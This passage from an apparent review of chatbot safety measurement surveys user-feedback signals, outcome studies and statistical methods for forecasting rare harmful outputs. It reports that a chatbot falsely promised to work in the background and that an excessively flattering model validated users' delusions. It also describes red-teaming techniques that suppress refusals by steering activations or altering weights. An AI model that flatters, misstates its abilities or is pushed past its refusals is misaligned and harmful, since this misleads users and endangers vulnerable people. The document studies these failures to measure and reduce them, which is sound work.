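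Its advantage is that users sometimes report what happened next. One user ran an Excel macro that ChatGPT had written and came back to say it had deleted all their data. Another waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do. A grader that saw only the original replies might not have known that either caused trouble.

However, users don't always react badly to replies that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Someone who is pleased to be told their suspicions are correct shows no drop in mood, so Sheahan's method would probably miss some of the cases that worried Sharma's team most.

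It is also poorly suited to detecting harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The person who might lose the money never wrote to ChatGPT, and the system flagged the conversation only because the messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

### Outcomes outside the conversation

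Very few studies connect chatbot use to what happens in people's lives. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers varied the version of the model and the instructions for using it. The companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), compares text with two kinds of voice, and personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. Participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

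In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Voice was associated with better well-being than text once the researchers accounted for time spent. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, though, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also didn't test the effect of unsafe replies, so it can't show how much harm a typical failure does.

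*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of much more serious outcomes. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected them through a form on its website. The people affected submitted 95 of the reports, and others, mostly relatives and partners, submitted 90. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. Four reports described a suicide.

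The percentages describe people who chose to report harm, so they don't measure how common such harm is among users. Nobody verified the accounts or had chat logs to compare them with, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. Most of the harm in reports that gave a date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but also that the number of users was growing anyway. Some of the logs in the study of 19 users came through the same support group, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

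Moore and colleagues also mention evidence from outside the support group, a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. To connect such cases to a failure rate, researchers would need to follow a large group of users over time, with access to their conversations and information about their health, and compare those who got bad replies with similar people who didn't. That would be intrusive even with consent, but without something like it, the connection between failure rates and harm will remain a guess.

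### Failures too rare to sample

Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations will probably miss it, but one billion would contain about 100 cases. If such a failure could lead to deaths, the developer needs a way to estimate the risk before release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolation. They estimate the probability that each query in a test set will draw out a particular harmful output, even if the model never produces it during the test. As the number of queries grows, so does the highest of these probabilities. Let p_n be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they found that approximately

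log(−log p_n) = α − β log n

The method fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose p_n is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 100,000 for n = 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.2, from 6 to 5, and the formula predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase. For 10,000 queries the exponent is 4.17, or about one in 15,000, and for 100,000 it is 3.47, or about one in 3,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 would be.

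Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using older Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

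Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores other ways of saying the same thing. The forecasts were still accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled complete replies. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test set, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their approach in response to the model. They also acknowledge that they tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set.

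The method needs a good estimate of how likely each query is to produce harm, and importance sampling can supply one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues build the more dangerous second model by adding a signal to the tested model's internal activity to make refusals less likely. They can then estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many replies for the same accuracy.

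Their results show that testing a single reply to each request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. After 10,000 attempts per request, 74.0% had produced at least one. Small changes in wording also affected the risk. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion, but it rose to about one in 700 for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. No practical number of samples could confirm the first estimate, but the researchers checked that the riskier rewordings produced harmful replies sooner.

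If a fraction F of queries have a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold and 10,000 users send one query each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those queries will. Angell and colleagues found that this formula predicted the worst cases well when they split their rewordings into test queries and unseen queries. Their method requires a reliable grader, access to the model's weights and a test set that resembles real use. The harmful requests in this experiment came from a benchmark, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter harm.

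*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* changes the weights of the second model and estimates the probabilities of rarer events, down to one in a billion. For the rarest events on GPT-2, 95% of estimates made from 128 replies each were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. But its tests were narrower. The models were small, the prompts were fixed, and the events in the GPT-2 test were appearances of particular words or word fragments.

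*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour without using the model's weights. The researchers generate random prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme replies, make variations on those and repeat. If two rounds each keep the top 10%, and 30% of the next group crosses the danger threshold, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the behaviour tested was excessively long replies, and the prompts came from a mathematical procedure instead of users. The researchers say their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

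None of these methods can estimate the risk from requests that nobody has thought to include, such as those that a new model's abilities make possible. Expert red teams can test those abilities. They can also judge whether a reply would really help someone cause harm, which is the fifth link in the chain. A grader checking for forbidden content doesn't assess this. Hard sets let the developer check whether a fix for a known problem works.

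Red teaming can't measure how likely a failure is. It may find failures that would never occur in practice, as Jones and colleagues note, and may miss others by searching in the wrong place. Finding a failure that could kill many people even once is reason enough to fix it, whatever its rate, but the rate matters much more when the failure is a mildly offensive reply.

### Are average rates the right thing to publish?

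Average rates suit common failures with limited consequences. If a model makes up facts in 300 of every 100,000 replies, a developer can see how many people are affected, decide whether to prioritize the problem over another, and check later whether a fix helped. If the developer publishes both a forecast rate and the actual rate after release, outsiders can also hold it to its forecast.

The average failure rate can fall while vulnerable users become worse off. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns for everyone, and 1% of turns come from vulnerable users. A new model fails in 100 of every 100,000 turns for vulnerable users and 8 for everyone else. The average falls to 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 100, or about 8.9, even though vulnerable users face ten times the risk they did before. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional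 content in ChatGPT conversations, and they recommend looking at specific groups for a similar reason. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general chat logs don't capture the long conversations and emotional dynamics involved in these harms, and that tests need data reflecting realistic use by vulnerable people.

An average failure rate is even less informative about deliberate misuse. If a model gives in to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, yet those attempts would hardly affect a rate based on a billion turns. The Claude study does not address deliberate misuse because it excluded users with malicious intentions.

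The strong objections to average failure rates are mainly objections to publishing them alone. A developer could also publish the share of users who got at least one unsafe reply, how many unsafe replies the worst-affected users got, and separate rates for conversations with signs of distress. OpenAI already estimates how many users show such signs, so it could probably measure a failure rate for those users. Rates for small groups would be less precise and might raise privacy concerns, which is a reason to publish ranges and combine categories where necessary.

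Moore and colleagues also want companies to go beyond rates and share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities. They report that 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter isn't a law, and a company could add safeguards without publishing how often they fail.
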